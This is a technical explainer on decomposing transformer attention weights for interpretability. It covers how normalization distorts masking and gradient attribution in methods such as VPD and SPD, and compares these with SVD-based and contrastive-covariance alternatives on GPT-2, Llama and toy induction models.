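The size of the querying token, $\rho(x_t)$, divides all of its scores. It acts as a temperature, so the attention pattern is more even when it is large and sharper when it is small. Suppose the querying token has the residual stream (3, 4), the head reads only the first entry, and two earlier tokens get scores of 1.70 and 0. Removing the piece that wrote the 4 multiplies both scores by 1.67, which changes the attention pattern from 0.85 and 0.15 to 0.94 and 0.06.

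The size of a key token, $\rho(x_s)$, divides only that token's score. Suppose both earlier tokens have the residual stream (3, 4), and each gets a score of twice its normalized first entry, or 1.70, so each receives half the attention. Removing the component that wrote the 4 at one of them raises that token's score to 2.83 and its share to 76 per cent, even though the head doesn't read the removed entry. The same removal would make a negative score more negative and leave a score of zero unchanged.

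That token's value is also computed from its normalized vector, so the value becomes 1.67 times as long too. Together with the larger share of attention, this makes the token's contribution to the head's output about 2.5 times as large. When a token attends to itself, both sizes shrink, so its score grows by a factor of 2.8.

In models with query and key biases, these factors apply only to the parts of the query and key that come from the residual stream, because the model adds the biases after the division.

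### One removal and many removals

The effects in these examples are large because a single piece supplies more than half of the squared length. A real residual stream is a sum of many contributions. If it consists of 100 pieces of equal length, all perpendicular to each other, removing some of them enlarges the rest as follows:

| Pieces removed | Factor on the rest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.005 |
| 10 | 1.05 |
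| 50 | 1.41 |
| 90 | 3.16 |
| 99 | 10 |

Removing one of 100 pieces enlarges the others by 0.5 per cent. Ninety-nine such effects add up to an increase of about 50 per cent, but removing 99 pieces together makes the remaining one ten times as large.

Parameter decomposition treats most subcomponents as unimportant on any given token, so it removes many at once. Suppose the important subcomponents together write a vector of length 5, 1,000 unimportant ones each write a vector of length 0.1, and all these vectors are perpendicular to one another. Removing one unimportant subcomponent increases the normalized size of the rest by about 0.01 per cent, while removing all 1,000 increases the normalized size of the important part by 18 per cent.

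Random masks would not reach the 18 per cent. If each of the 1,000 masks is uniform between 0 and 1, the random differences average out, and the important part grows by about 11 per cent in nearly every run. But an adversarial optimizer can set all the masks to 0. VPD also masks a different subset of the weight matrices at each training step, which varies the amount of shrinkage further. In the four-layer model, the size can't fall to zero because VPD never masks the embedding that each token starts with.

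### What the four-layer model shows

VPD leaves normalization running in every masked run, so each test includes the rescaling. This is the most faithful of the workarounds, because the masked weights have to work in the network as it is. But a subcomponent can get a high causal importance just by keeping the residual stream at its usual size, in which case we might learn little about its function from the direction it writes in.

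Normalization may be harder to understand than Bushnaq and colleagues hope. Heimersheim cites work on toy models in which LayerNorm was the only nonlinearity, and Baroni and colleagues write that LayerNorm can carry out complex functions in toy models.

The losses that Bushnaq and colleagues report offer only indirect evidence of how much masking changes the divisors. The loss is 2.72 with every subcomponent in place, 2.84 with random masks, and 2.94 with only the subcomponents of nonzero importance. Removing all the unimportant subcomponents thus raises the loss more than removing about half of each. A shrinking residual stream would produce this order, but so would removing many small, useful contributions. Bushnaq and colleagues also measured the mean squared error in the hidden activations, which was 0.41 with random masks and 0.85 with the predicted importances as masks. These errors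 could come from changes in direction as well as in length.

Repeating the masked runs with the divisors from the original run could separate the two explanations. If the loss then fell from 2.94 to nearly 2.72, the rescaling would have caused most of the damage.

### Holding the divisor at its original value

Recording the divisors and reusing them is common in interpretability research, and it resembles holding attention patterns fixed. Normalization becomes multiplication by a known number, so contributions add up across layers. If earlier pieces wrote the vectors $w_i$ at token $s$, a key subcomponent's activation is

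$$V_K \cdot n_s = \sum_i \frac{V_K \cdot w_i}{\rho(x_s)}.$$

Each term shows how much one earlier piece contributes to the activation. This could help trace mechanisms from one attention layer to the next, which Bushnaq and colleagues have not yet studied.

Using recorded divisors leaves the unmasked network's behavior exactly the same but changes the result of removing a piece. Without the piece that wrote the 4, the vector in the example becomes (0.85, 0) instead of (1.41, 0). The altered network also can't run on its remaining weights alone, because it needs one recorded divisor per token for every normalization, and these divisors still depend on the removed pieces.

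Baroni and colleagues measured this approximation's error in GPT-2 Small. They removed one attention head's output at a time from the final residual stream and compared the actual change in the correct next token's logit with the change predicted with a fixed divisor. On 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average error was 49 per cent of the average true effect, with a confidence interval from 30 to 66 per cent.

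A small change in the vector's size can cause an error this large. Suppose the logit is 20 and a head contributes 0.3 of it at the fixed divisor. If removing the head also shrinks the vector by 0.5 per cent, normalization raises the remaining 19.7 to 19.8. The logit falls by 0.2 instead of the predicted 0.3, so the prediction is 50 per cent too high.

The result may exaggerate the practical problem. Rescaling also moves the logits of other words, and a shift common to all logits doesn't change the predicted probabilities. The experiment also covers only whole heads and the last normalization. A fixed divisor is more accurate for a small piece that writes at right angles to the rest of the stream, because halving the piece's length halves its direct effect but cuts the change in the stream's size to about a quarter. For a piece that writes in the same direction as the rest, the relative error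 doesn't shrink as the piece gets shorter.

### Gradients through the division

Gradients go wrong in a different way. Here are three calculations of what happens to the normalized vector (0.85, 1.13) when one removes the piece that wrote the 4:

| Method | Change in first entry | Change in second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Actual removal | +0.57 | −1.13 |
| Fixed divisor | 0 | −1.13 |
| Gradient through the division | +0.54 | −0.41 |

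The fixed divisor captures the direct effect but misses the rescaling. The gradient captures most of the rescaling but greatly understates the direct effect. This is because lengthening the vector slightly doesn't change its normalized version, so the gradient is zero along the vector's own direction.

For the same reason, the gradient estimates for all the pieces that wrote a vector add up to zero. In the example, the estimated effect of removing the piece that wrote the 3 is to lower the first entry by 0.54, and the estimate for the other piece is a rise of the same size. These estimates therefore can't be read as shares of an activation. With a fixed divisor, the pieces contribute 0.85 and 0 to the first entry, which can be read as shares because they add up to its value.

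When Bushnaq and colleagues trace influence between subcomponents, they exclude indirect effects by stopping the gradients at all subcomponents other than the source. They describe no special treatment of RMSNorm, so their attributions probably have this property as well.

However, normalization may not be the main source of error in gradient methods. Baroni and colleagues tested attribution patching, the method that Kramár and colleagues improved for queries and keys, on models without normalization. It was not significantly more accurate on these models, although earlier literature had led them to expect that it would be. Those models still have saturated softmax and the nonlinear functions in the MLP blocks.

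### Removing normalization by fine-tuning

A more drastic workaround replaces every divisor with a constant that is the same for all inputs. The size of GPT-2's residual stream varies little between texts, except at the first token and at end-of-text tokens, where it tends to be much larger. Even so, Heimersheim found that replacing all the divisors in GPT-2 Small at once broke the model beyond repair. The loss stayed far above 20, compared with about 3.1 for the original model, or the calculation failed.

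Heimersheim successfully replaced the divisors with constants one at a time, training the model further between replacements so it could adjust. The normalizations before the MLP blocks came first, then those for queries and keys, then those for values, and finally the one before the output. The first token and the end-of-text tokens had their own constant until near the end.

The values were more sensitive to the change than the queries and keys, and only the values needed the special constant for end-of-text tokens. This may be because the vectors at these tokens are very long. If a vector is ten times the average length, dividing it by the average leaves its value ten times too long.

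The best version took about 500 million tokens of text and two hours on one graphics processor. Heimersheim compared it with a copy fine-tuned the same way but with its normalization kept. On OpenWebText, the dataset used for fine-tuning, the loss was 3.000 without normalization and 2.966 with it. On the Pile, a broader collection of text, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim roughly estimates that a difference of 0.05 is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, was 29.5 per cent without normalization and 30.0 per cent with it, but this comparison is less informative because guessing gives 25 per cent.

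Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They added a training loss that penalizes differences in size between tokens, which made the process more stable. These are the increases in loss for the models without normalization:

| Model | OpenWebText, compared with fine-tuned copy | Filtered Pile, compared with fine-tuned copy | Filtered Pile, compared with original |
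|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.067 | 0.065 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.025 | 0.063 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.025 |

Fine-tuning alone raised the loss on the Pile, so comparing against a fine-tuned copy better measures what normalization contributes. For GPT-2 Large, nearly all of the 0.081 difference comes from fine-tuning.

The filtering also matters because it leaves out sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as control characters. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without normalization had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. The median losses were 1.09 and 1.01, so a small number of sequences caused the high average. Baroni and colleagues attribute it to the model's extreme overconfidence on those sequences. This suggests that normalization protects the model on unusual input, even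 if it matters little on typical text.

Longer fine-tuning didn't close the remaining gap. Removing the normalizations before the MLP blocks caused the largest jumps in loss, while removing those for queries, keys and values caused only small jumps. Attention may depend less on the division, but the MLP normalizations were also removed first, before the model had any chance to adapt.

*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes a gentler procedure that fades out all the internal normalizations together and keeps the final one. Its losses on the same four models are in the same range as those of Baroni and colleagues. In such a model, the scores are no longer divided by the sizes of the tokens' vectors, but the final normalization still rescales the logits.

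### A different network

In the models without any normalization, a fixed divisor is exactly right, and Baroni and colleagues measured an error of 0 per cent for the direct effects of heads. But these models differ from the originals. Neurons that apparently regulate confidence in GPT-2 are inactive in them, so at least one mechanism is missing. The training loss on the residual stream's size may also have changed the weights to keep its length steady, which was unnecessary with normalization. Decomposing such a model could therefore reveal subcomponents with no counterpart in GPT-2.

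Baroni and colleagues recommend caution when using these models as stand-ins for the originals. Heimersheim doesn't know whether findings would transfer, but suggests that the model's good performance makes fixed divisors less worrying in general. That argument is weak, because the performance of a network trained to work without normalization doesn't show how much the original relies on it, and the 49 per cent error came from the original GPT-2 Small.

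Removing normalization also makes the weights more ambiguous. A matrix $M$ can transform the residual stream without changing the model's output if every matrix that writes to the stream applies $M$ and every matrix that reads from it applies the inverse. With RMSNorm and folded scales, $M$ must preserve the length of every vector, so it can only be a rotation or reflection. For a residual stream with 768 entries, such a matrix has 294,528 free parameters. Without normalization, $M$ can be any invertible matrix, which has 589,824.

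Karbevski and Mijoski use this freedom to prove that one can replace a single layer's query matrix with the identity in a model without normalization. They cite the fine-tuned GPT-2 models as a case where this is possible after training. In a decomposition, the same freedom makes the lengths of read vectors and the angles between them arbitrary. The static interaction strength has those lengths as factors, so it is arbitrary too, but the data-dependent strength is the same for every equivalent version of the network.

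### Models that also normalize queries and keys

QK-norm is an additional normalization that some models apply to each head's query and key before taking their dot product. Karbevski and Mijoski note that several leading models use it without any apparent harm. Leaving out its learned scales, the score becomes

$$z_{t,s} = \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\;\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\lVert q_t\rVert\,\lVert k_s\rVert}.$$

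The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the query and the key. With 128 dimensions per head, the score is always between −11.3 and 11.3.

If the queries and keys have no biases, QK-norm removes the temperature effect described earlier. Shrinking a token's residual stream multiplies its whole query or key by one number, and QK-norm's division cancels that number. In the example where removing the 4 raised a key's score from 1.70 to 2.83, the score would not change with QK-norm. The value would still become 1.67 times as long, because QK-norm doesn't apply to values.

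However, the subcomponents inside a head now rescale each other. Suppose one query subcomponent contributes (3, 0) to a head's query and another contributes (0, 4). As with the residual stream, removing the second reduces the vector's length from 5 to 3, so normalization makes the remaining contribution 1.67 times as large. Each pair's term in the score therefore depends on all the other query and key subcomponents at those tokens, so the terms no longer add up independently, even before softmax.

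Removing a subcomponent could cause more rescaling under QK-norm than in the residual stream, because fewer subcomponents contribute to a query. In the second layer of the four-layer model, about 19 subcomponents are important on an average token, spread over six matrices. In a similar model with QK-norm, two or three subcomponents might contribute most of a query, so removing one would change the query's length considerably.

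Normalization would also change the effect of partial masks. If a single subcomponent supplies the whole query, a mask of 0.01 makes the query a hundred times shorter, but normalization restores its length. Only a mask of exactly 0 has an effect, which is to make the attention uniform. Random masks would almost never be exactly 0, so they could make an essential subcomponent look unimportant, whereas VPD's optimizer can set a mask to 0. In practice, other subcomponents usually contribute a little to the query. Once the main contribution is small enough, normalization would scale up these previously negligible contributions to full length, and they would determine where the head attends.

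The learned scales of QK-norm don't fold into the query and key matrices, because they apply after the head divides each query and key by its length. Multiplying them into the matrices would change that length. A decomposition would have to keep the scales as separate, fixed parameters.

GPT-2-small, which Christensen and Smith decomposed, and the four-layer model both lack QK-norm, so the results for these models don't show how strong these effects would be.

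## How can a method tell at which token a component matters?

SPD and VPD need a causal importance for every subcomponent at every token, because it sets the minimum value of that subcomponent's mask at that token. For an attention matrix, the vector at a token often doesn't contain enough information to predict the causal importance. Whether a subcomponent matters at one token can depend on other tokens, including later ones.

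The original SPD gives each subcomponent its own small predictor network, which works on one token at a time. Its input is either the subcomponent's activation or the token's whole vector, so it has to give two tokens with the same vector the same importance. Christensen and Smith give the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". When "manager" is the querying token, the second "bank" probably matters more than the first, but the predictor can't reflect this if both have the same vector.

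Suppose a value subcomponent has an activation of 5 at both occurrences of "bank", and a head gives 1 per cent of its attention to the first and 90 per cent to the second. Removing the subcomponent at the first "bank" lowers its contribution to the head's output by 0.05, while removing it at the second lowers it by 4.5. Its importance should therefore be close to 0 at the first and close to 1 at the second. If both tokens shared one importance, a value of 1 would keep the subcomponent at the first "bank", where it is unnecessary, and a value of 0 would damage the output by removing it at the second.

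The two vectors can differ. GPT-2 adds position information to each token's vector at the start, and Christensen and Smith note that this may be enough to tell queries and keys apart. RoPE rotates queries and keys only after the matrices produce them, so in the first layer of a RoPE model, both occurrences of "bank" have the same input. In later layers the vectors differ because earlier attention blocks have added context from words such as "river".

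This context comes only from preceding tokens, though, so the vector at the second "bank" doesn't indicate that "manager" will follow. A predictor that uses only this vector can at best learn how often a later word needs the subcomponent. Real text also has querying tokens other than "manager". Each subcomponent has one mask per token, so its importance at "bank" must be high if any later prediction depends on it.

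### A small attention network for each matrix

Christensen and Smith solve this by letting the predictor combine information from all tokens. They place a minimal attention layer, with one head and only query, key and value matrices, before the small predictor networks. For the token at position $n$, it computes

$$\bar{x}_n = \Big(\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{q_n K^\top + r_n}{\sqrt{d}}\Big) V\Big) \oplus x_n, \qquad g_{c,n} = \sigma\big(\gamma_c(\bar{x}_n)\big)$$

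Here $q_n$, $K$ and $V$ are the predictor's own query, keys and values, not those of the target model. The learned numbers $r_n$ depend on the offset between tokens, and $\oplus$ concatenates two vectors. The predictor network $\gamma_c$ for subcomponent $c$ receives a summary of the whole sequence and the vector at the token. $\sigma$ keeps the result between 0 and 1, apart from a slight slope outside that range that helps training. The offsets run in both directions, so the prediction for "bank" can use "manager".

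The extra attention layer slows training, especially on long sequences. These are the training steps per second on a toy task:

| Predictor | 64 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Activation only | 12 | 9 |
| Whole vector | 13 | 10 |
| With attention | 10 | 2 |
| With attention, using FlexAttention | 10 | 6 |

The attention predictor runs at 60 per cent of the speed of the whole-vector predictor on 1,024 tokens when it uses FlexAttention, a tool that generates efficient attention code. Christensen and Smith compared the predictors' speed but not the quality of the resulting decompositions.

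### One transformer for all subcomponents

VPD replaces the separate predictors with a single transformer. At each token, it takes the vectors that enter the 24 decomposed matrices, normalized separately and joined into one vector of 27,648 entries. A linear layer compresses this to 2,048 entries. Eight transformer layers then process the sequence, with attention to both earlier and later tokens, and a final linear layer produces all 38,912 importances.

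Bushnaq and colleagues give the dimensions of this network, from which one can estimate its size:

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 27,648 × 2,048 | 57 million |
| Attention, 8 layers | 8 × 4 × 2,048 × 2,048 | 134 million |
| MLPs, 8 layers | 8 × 2 × 2,048 × 8,192 | 268 million |
| Output layer | 2,048 × 38,912 | 80 million |
| Total | | 539 million |

The predictor is eight times the size of the 67-million-parameter language model and 19 times the size of the 28 million weights that VPD decomposes. VPD trains about 660 million numbers in total, counting the predictor and the read and write vectors.

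Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The decomposition used about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of what the language model had trained on. By this rule, training the predictor alone took about twice as much computation as training the language model. The repeated masked runs of the language model add to that.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest giving the predictor between half and twice as many layers as the target model. With only two layers, this predictor would still have about 237 million parameters. They also make it wider than the target because it has to hold information from all of the target's layers at once. If a larger model needed a predictor of the same relative width and depth, the predictor's transformer layers would again have about 14 times as many weights as the target's. However, they haven't closely studied which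 depth works best, so a smaller predictor might be enough.

A large predictor can still get the importances wrong, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a more sophisticated architecture would predict them more accurately.

For a single prompt, an optimizer can also adjust the importances directly. Goodfire, where VPD's lead researchers work, describes this for the text `<u,v>` in its web edition of the VPD research. After "v", the four-layer model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. When the optimizer used the importances as masks, it found 14 subcomponents that predicted the bracket correctly but failed completely under adversarial masks. For the same bracket after "u", where the model is less confident, optimizing against adversarial masks left 162 subcomponents. So the number of subcomponents that seem to matter depends heavily on how strictly one tests the importances.

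### Decomposing an induction circuit

Christensen and Smith presented their attention predictor at a 2025 NeurIPS workshop, with a test of it on a small transformer that performs induction. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. Each training sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 128. A special marker token appeared once at a random position and again at the end, and the model had to predict the answer token, which was the token that followed the first marker.

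The model had two layers with one attention head each, vectors of 16 entries, and no MLP blocks or normalization. Both the original training and the decomposition measured the loss only on the last token. The task requires two steps. In the first layer, the answer token attends to the marker before it and receives the information that it follows a marker. In the second layer, the final marker attends to the answer token and copies its identity.

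Each of the six matrices had 100 subcomponents available. The table shows how many were important on average at each kind of token, and how many the decomposition used in total:

| Matrix | First marker | Answer token | Final marker | Other tokens | Total used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First query | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.001 | 1 |
| First key | 1.000 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.183 | 1 |
| First value | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
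| Second query | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 1 |
| Second key | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second value | 0 | 5.053 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

The result closely matches the expected two steps. The main exception is the first key subcomponent, which is also important at about 18 per cent of the other tokens.

Some of these importances would be impossible to predict from one token's vector. The answer token is an ordinary token, and in the first layer its vector contains only its identity and position, so the predictor can recognize it only by using the marker next to it. The first value matrix matches the "bank" example even more closely, because this model adds position information to the inputs of the query and key matrices but not the value matrices. The two markers therefore have the same input to the first value matrix, yet the subcomponent's importance is 1 at the first marker and 0 at the final one.

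The second value matrix is the only one that needs more than one subcomponent. Christensen and Smith believe this is because the final marker must receive enough information to distinguish the answer from every other token in the vocabulary, and a single direction can't carry that much. This is plausible, since even in two dimensions, 128 evenly spaced directions would be less than 3 degrees apart, making confident predictions difficult.

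It is less clear whether the 11 subcomponents are 11 mechanisms or parts of one. Only about five are important for any one answer, so different answers must use different subsets. They could still be parts of a single higher-rank copying mechanism that the minimality loss has split so that each answer needs only some of them.

To test the first step, Christensen and Smith removed the position information from the answer token's query while leaving it in the marker's key. The answer token's attention to the first marker fell from 1.0 to 0.094. If the head can only attend backward and the marker's position is random, uniform attention would average about 0.06, so little of the original preference remained. This supports their conclusion that the first key subcomponent works by matching each token's position to the next one, although the test changed the query's input rather than the key subcomponent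 itself.

They also compared SPD with a greedy method based on singular value decomposition. At each step, this method tries deleting the smallest remaining singular value from each matrix in turn and keeps the deletion that changes the output least. It stops when the output error exceeds a set limit. SPD matched the full model's output with fewer pieces. The greedy method is a fairly weak baseline, though, because a small singular value can still be important. It also deletes a piece at every token, while SPD can keep it at one token and remove it at another.

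The output error of about 0.0001 with the predicted importances as masks is limited evidence that the decomposition is faithful, because Christensen and Smith also trained on this error. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that such training makes nearly perfect results with these masks trivial to get, whether or not the decomposition reflects the original computation. The 14 subcomponents in the bracket example passed the same kind of test and then failed under adversarial masks. Christensen and Smith also trained with random masks, which makes it harder for an unfaithful decomposition to reach a low error, but they didn't search for the masks that cause the largest error.

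### Why the attention patterns differ

In this masked run, the KL divergence between the first layer's original and masked attention patterns is the 0.385 mentioned earlier, probably because the masked head attends evenly wherever its query subcomponent is unimportant. The second layer's divergence is only 0.002, although its query subcomponent is also important at just one token. If the averages cover all querying tokens, the second layer's original head must attend almost evenly at the other tokens, while the first layer's apparently doesn't.

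The first head's position matching isn't specific to the marker, so the head might attend to the preceding token throughout the sequence. If it attended only to the preceding token everywhere, and spread its attention evenly in the masked run, the divergence would average about 3.2. The actual average is 0.385, which suggests a weaker preference, or a strong one at only some tokens.

Either way, if the difference is confined to tokens where the task doesn't use the head's output, the decomposition still describes what the head contributes to the answer and leaves out only the other things it does. A less favorable possibility is that the masked head also attends differently at the answer token and the second layer compensates. Measuring the divergence at the answer token alone would distinguish these cases, but Christensen and Smith report only an average for each layer.

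### Two sentences in GPT-2-small

Christensen and Smith's test on GPT-2-small used two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Two sentences use only a small part of the model, so training could write a new shortcut into the unused weights. To discourage this, they added losses that replace only a random subset of the layers at a time. Of the 96 active subcomponents, two in the first MLP block were specific to the tokens "obe" and "Bryant", and one was specific to "Woods". Suppressing these directions in the original model made the correct sport much less likely while leaving unrelated facts largely unaffected, including those in 100 test sentences. For Bryant, the effect was largest when they suppressed both directions. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete, so the edit affected only the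 step from athlete to sport. These results suggest that some facts enter the computation as early as the first MLP block, but two examples can't show how common this is.

Later descriptions differ on how much of GPT-2-small this experiment decomposed. Bushnaq and colleagues mention "a single layer" in one place and "parts of a larger model" in another. Christensen and Smith don't list the matrices, but several details point to more than one layer. They compare the 96 subcomponents with the size of the whole model, and they describe decompositions that kept the other layers sparse only by concentrating activity in the last layer. They also warn about query and key matrices with no active subcomponents, which suggests that they decomposed attention matrices. However, the facts they traced were in an MLP block, and their settings for this experiment specify the whole-vector predictor, not the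 one with attention. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well the attention predictor works in a real language model.

### Why same-token grouping misses attention circuits

Even with correct importances at every token, one still has to work out which subcomponents belong to the same mechanism. VPD groups them by how often they are important at the same token. Its grouping algorithm tries to minimize a description length,

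$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,\big(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\big),$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of tokens at which any member of group $i$ is important, and $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in the group. The first term is the cost of identifying the group, and the second is the cost of describing its contents. The setting $\alpha$ determines how much the contents count.

Take two subcomponents that are important equally often. If a fraction $p$ of the tokens that need one also need the other, merging them lowers the cost approximately when

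$$\alpha < \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{\log_2 k}{2}.$$

With 10,000 groups and an overlap of one half, they merge if $\alpha$ is below about 6.6. If they never overlap, the right side is zero, so they don't merge for any positive $\alpha$.

This rule would wrongly sort the toy induction circuit's subcomponents into groups that correspond to neither attention step. The first query subcomponent is important at the answer token, while the first key and value subcomponents are important at the first marker. The algorithm would therefore tend to group the first query with the second key and value subcomponents, which are also important at the answer token, rather than with the key it matches. The second query would be alone at the final marker.

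The bracket example shows the same limitation in a real language model. One group Goodfire reports contains a value subcomponent from the second layer and two from the third, all important at the opening bracket. The algorithm can connect them across layers because they act at the same token. But the query subcomponents used to find the bracket act at "v", so co-occurrence at one token is no basis for including them.

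Constantly active subcomponents create the opposite problem. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the query and key subcomponents that together direct attention to recent tokens in the four-layer model's second layer are both important at nearly every token. They overlap on at least 96.5 per cent of tokens. The algorithm might group them correctly, but two unrelated subcomponents with the same frequencies would overlap just as much.

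Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores correlations between different tokens. One could count how often a query subcomponent at one token and a key subcomponent at another are important together. In a 512-token sequence, this means checking 131,328 pairs of positions instead of 512 positions. Most of these pairs would be irrelevant, so one would also need to account for where the head attends and how strongly the two subcomponents interact there.

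## What other ways are there to split attention weights?

VPD needs a long training run, a predictor eight times the size of the model and a search for damaging masks. Other methods avoid much of this by computing directions algebraically, estimating them from chosen prompts, learning them from gradients or using features already found in the activations. Most don't produce pieces that add up to the weights.

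### Singular directions of a whole head

Ahmad and colleagues apply the singular value decomposition to each head's QK circuit and OV circuit. For the QK circuit,

$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top,$$

where $u_k$ reads from the querying token, $v_k$ reads from the token it might attend to, and the singular value $\sigma_k$ is the strength of their interaction. Decomposing the product avoids the problem of the arbitrary basis inside the head. Each query direction also interacts with exactly one key direction. A mask on $\sigma_k$ can therefore switch off one term of the attention score and leave the others as they are, which no choice of VPD masks can do.

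To include biases, the method appends a constant 1 to each token's vector, which adds a row to the OV circuit. This row is the value bias multiplied by the output matrix, plus the head's equal share of the output bias. Heads in GPT-2 Small have 64 dimensions, so the QK circuit still has rank 64. The OV circuit can have rank 65 because the output bias doesn't pass through the head.

The singular directions stay fixed during training. Only their masks change, and they minimize

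$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_m) + \lambda \sum_k m_k,$$

where $p$ and $p_m$ are the predictions of the original and masked models. Each task gets a single set of masks, whereas VPD chooses new ones at every token. Softmax and LayerNorm run normally in the masked model.

When a mask removes part of an OV circuit or MLP matrix, the method replaces it with the value that direction would have on a slightly altered prompt. It deletes removed parts of a QK circuit without replacing them. Ahmad and colleagues argue that mixing two prompts inside one softmax would give misleading scores, which could make a useful direction seem unnecessary. As in SPD, a head that loses its whole QK circuit still attends evenly.

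They tested the method on three tasks. In the first, the model reads that Mary and John went to a store and John gave a drink to someone, and it has to answer "Mary". In the second, it has to give a year later than a given one, and in the third, the right pronoun for a named person.

| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / original | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 91.3% | 0.21 | 70% / 79% | 77% |
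| Years | 95.2% | 0.23 | Not reported | 33% |
| Pronouns | 96.8% | 0.13 | 75% / 77% | 86% |

Exact match is apparently the share of prompts on which both models give the same answer. The 33 per cent for years is less bad than it looks, because many different years can be correct answers to a prompt, but it hardly supports the claim that removing these directions had minimal impact.

Ahmad and colleagues found several apparent functions within one head that earlier researchers had labeled a "name mover". One direction's activation averages 3.5 on names and −4.4 on words for actions. Another responds to names, often more strongly at their first mention, and a third picks out the first token of the sequence. For the pronoun task, they replaced the activations of gender-related OV directions with the average for the opposite gender and amplified the singular values by up to 20 times. At the highest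 amplifications, this reversed nearly all predictions. These directions can therefore control the pronoun, but a test with such large amplification is a poor guide to how much the model normally relies on them.

Other work also looks for a few important directions in attention. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) traces parts of GPT-2's circuit for the name task, including redundant paths, and identifies features that heads use to communicate. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) presents methods for finding low-dimensional features that the model writes into tokens and attention then reads.

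### Mechanisms that overlap

Singular directions are always perpendicular, but a network's mechanisms need not be. Suppose a head has one mechanism that raises the score when both tokens contain the direction (1, 0), and another that does the same for (0.6, 0.8). The QK circuit is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}.$$

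Its singular values are 1.6 and 0.4, with directions proportional to (2, 1) and (1, −2). If both tokens are (1, 0), the score is 1.36, and the first singular piece contributes 1.28 of it. Both numbers are the same if both tokens are (0.6, 0.8). The first piece therefore merges the two mechanisms, and no mask on the singular pieces can remove one and keep the other.

The rank also limits the number of pieces, but this isn't always a problem. In the second layer of the four-layer model, a QK circuit built from VPD's 15 query and 48 key subcomponents has a rank of at most 15, so a singular value decomposition could describe each head in 15 terms or fewer, instead of 720 pairs. But each term would usually mix several query and several key subcomponents.

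Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that fixed singular vectors may be too restrictive. Fixing them does prevent training from creating pieces to fit particular inputs, as in the lookup table. But a model with RoPE has a different QK circuit at every offset, and generally different singular vectors for each. The experiments avoid this problem because they use GPT-2, which doesn't have RoPE.

### Comparing matching and nonmatching keys

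Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a feature that a person has chosen, such as the category a token belongs to. For each query $q$, they select one key $k^+$ that matches it in this feature and another, $k^-$, that doesn't, while keeping other properties the same as far as possible. They then average the outer products and subtract:

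$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^\top\big]$$

Suppose the first entry of every query and key encodes the category, with 1 for fruit and −1 for animals, and the second encodes something unrelated. A fruit query can be (1, 1) or (1, −1), with the matching key (1, 1) and the nonmatching key (−1, 1). The difference between the outer products is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix} \text{ for the first query and } \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\-2&0\end{pmatrix} \text{ for the second.}$$

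Their average has a 2 in the upper left corner and zeros elsewhere, so only the category remains. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives the feature's directions in the query and key spaces. Lee and colleagues estimate its rank as the number of singular values needed to make up 99 per cent of the sum of their squares. The method needs no training.

They first tested it on single attention heads trained to find an item by two hidden properties. The method recovered the correct rank of both properties as long as the ranks summed to less than the head's dimension. Swapping two keys' coordinates in both recovered subspaces moved all the attention from one token to the other. When the properties needed more dimensions than the head had, the head stored them in superposition and the method no longer recovered the correct ranks.

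The main experiments used Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, with a repetition on Qwen 3-4B Instruct:

- **Categories.** The prompts listed items such as fruits, animals and vehicles and then asked for one category. In the heads that attended most selectively to the requested items, each of five categories had rank one. Swapping keys within the resulting five-dimensional subspace moved much more attention than swapping within a random one, but not all of it.
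- **Objects in boxes.** The prompts described nine objects in labeled boxes and asked where one of them was. Nine heads attended to the correct box with an accuracy of at least 30 per cent. A subspace for the object's place in the list usually had rank 2 or 3, and one for the object's identity usually had rank 9 or 10. Swapping both moved most of the attention.

Lee and colleagues also split the query into a part for list position, a part for identity and a remainder. Attention scores are linear in the query, so the three contributions add up exactly to the full score. Where the position and identity subspaces overlap, the shared part counts toward whichever one they subtract first.

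This method explains the score before softmax, and the swaps then test the effect on the attention pattern. It uses queries and keys computed after normalization, so it doesn't trace how an earlier component affects the divisor. The results also depend somewhat on the basis inside the head. If a matrix $M$ transforms the queries and its inverse transpose transforms the keys, $\Delta C$ becomes $M\,\Delta C\,M^{-1}$. This has the same exact rank but can have different singular values, so the 99 per cent rule could give a different answer for an equivalent network.

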